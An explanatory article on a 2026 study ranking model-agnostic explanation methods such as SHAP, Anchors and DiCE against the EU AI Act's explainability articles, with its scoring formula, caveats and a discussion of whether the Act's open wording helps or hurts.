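In April 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) gave developers a first ranking of explanation methods by how well they would satisfy the Act. It rated ten methods that work with any kind of model, chosen because at least ten of 30 recent surveys had cited them.

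In one study, researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties. The legal expert among them then worked out which of these properties each article of the EU AI Act requires, although the Act doesn't use these terms.

| Property | Meaning | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false positives | Names only inputs that mattered | Required | Preferable |
| No false negatives | Leaves out no input that mattered | Required | Required |
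| Completeness | Covers the model's full rationale | Not required | Within reason |
| Stability | Gives similar cases similar explanations | Required | Required |
| Adversarial robustness | Is hard to manipulate | Partly required | Required |
| Sparsity | Uses few inputs or rules | Required | Not required |
| Level of detail | Is specific and not aggregated | Not required | Not required |

The first three properties make up *faithfulness*, the next two *robustness* and the last two *complexity*. A required property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. The score for each group is:

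group score = Σ (weight × rating ÷ 5) ÷ Σ weights

The overall score is the average of the groups that the article requires. For example, DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, scores as follows under Article 86:

- Faithfulness: (1 × 5/5 + 1 × 3/5) ÷ 2 = 0.80
- Robustness: (1 × 1/5 + 0.5 × 4/5) ÷ 1.5 = 0.40
- Complexity: 4/5 = 0.80
- Overall: (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.80) ÷ 3 = 0.67

Sovrano and colleagues printed only the top three methods for each article, but the other scores follow from their ratings and formula. The last column covers Article 11, which requires providers to write technical documentation before selling a system.

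| Method | Article 86 | Articles 13–14 | Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (Shapley feature attribution) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Anchors (short if-then rules for one case) | 0.68 | 0.53 | Excluded |
| RuleSHAP (rules guided by SHAP) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.67 | 0.61 | Excluded |
| RuleFit (rules from many decision trees) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Decision tree | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 |

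Anchors and DiCE drop out under Article 11 because they explain single cases, and the documentation has to describe the system as a whole.

The study rated decision trees only as imitations of other models, which they may copy badly. It left out trees that make the decisions themselves, so it doesn't show that companies should avoid decision trees.

The result for counterfactuals depends heavily on DiCE's stability rating. DiCE got a 1 because it starts its search at random and can return different answers each time. With SHAP's rating of 4, it would tie with SHAP at 0.80. A program that tries every single change to a four-input scorecard would find the same list on every run, so the low rating reflects DiCE more than counterfactuals in general. SHAP's top marks for faithfulness depend on an exact calculation rather than the usual approximation.

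Sovrano and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate the first set of ratings, then revised all of them after comparing the methods in the literature. The rankings held when they raised or lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2. They didn't report a similar check on the ratings, though a one-point change can move a method from fourth place to second.

Large gaps in the scores are probably meaningful. LIME, an older attribution method, scores only 0.40 under Article 86 and has no rating above 3. A developer could reasonably use the ranking to drop such a method from a shortlist, but not to choose between methods that score 0.67 and 0.68. Sovrano and colleagues say that the scores are not proof of compliance, and they leave tests in real deployments for later work.

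None of the listed properties measures whether an explanation relates to the legal conditions. An attribution that faithfully reports that calls to the helpline lowered an applicant's chances could still score perfectly. The ten methods also can't show how much weight the official gave to the output, which is part of what Article 86 requires the deployer to explain.

### Does open wording help or hurt?

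Words like "appropriate" allow for users' different needs. Someone confirming a face match needs the two photographs side by side, while a loan officer needs the entries a score is based on. Detailed rules would also have become outdated. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before most people had used a language model. If it had prescribed an explanation method then, it might well have chosen feature attribution, which does little to help an official check whether a drafted letter cites real law.

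Courts can also make vague words more precise, as the Court of Justice did with "meaningful information" in the Austrian credit case. But that took years, and a developer has to decide now what to put on the screen. An official who receives the finished tool also has no test for whether the output shows enough. The European Union acknowledges in its amendments that timely standards and guidance are important to reduce the risk of countries interpreting the rules differently.

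Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only delayed the problem. This is a different criticism from saying that the Act is unclear, but a company that can't tell when it has done enough may not be able to distinguish the two.

A standard could specify the result precisely and leave the method open. A provider might give trained officials 200 past cases, 20 of them with planted errors such as another person's payroll return. It would count how many errors they catch and how many correct outputs they reject, since someone who rejects everything catches every error. The pass mark could depend on what is at stake. The same test would work for a score, a map marker or a paragraph of text.

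The test would need cases with agreed answers, and officials who know they are being tested may be more careful than they are at work. The test would also miss indirect discrimination. To catch that, the standard would have to require figures broken down by group.
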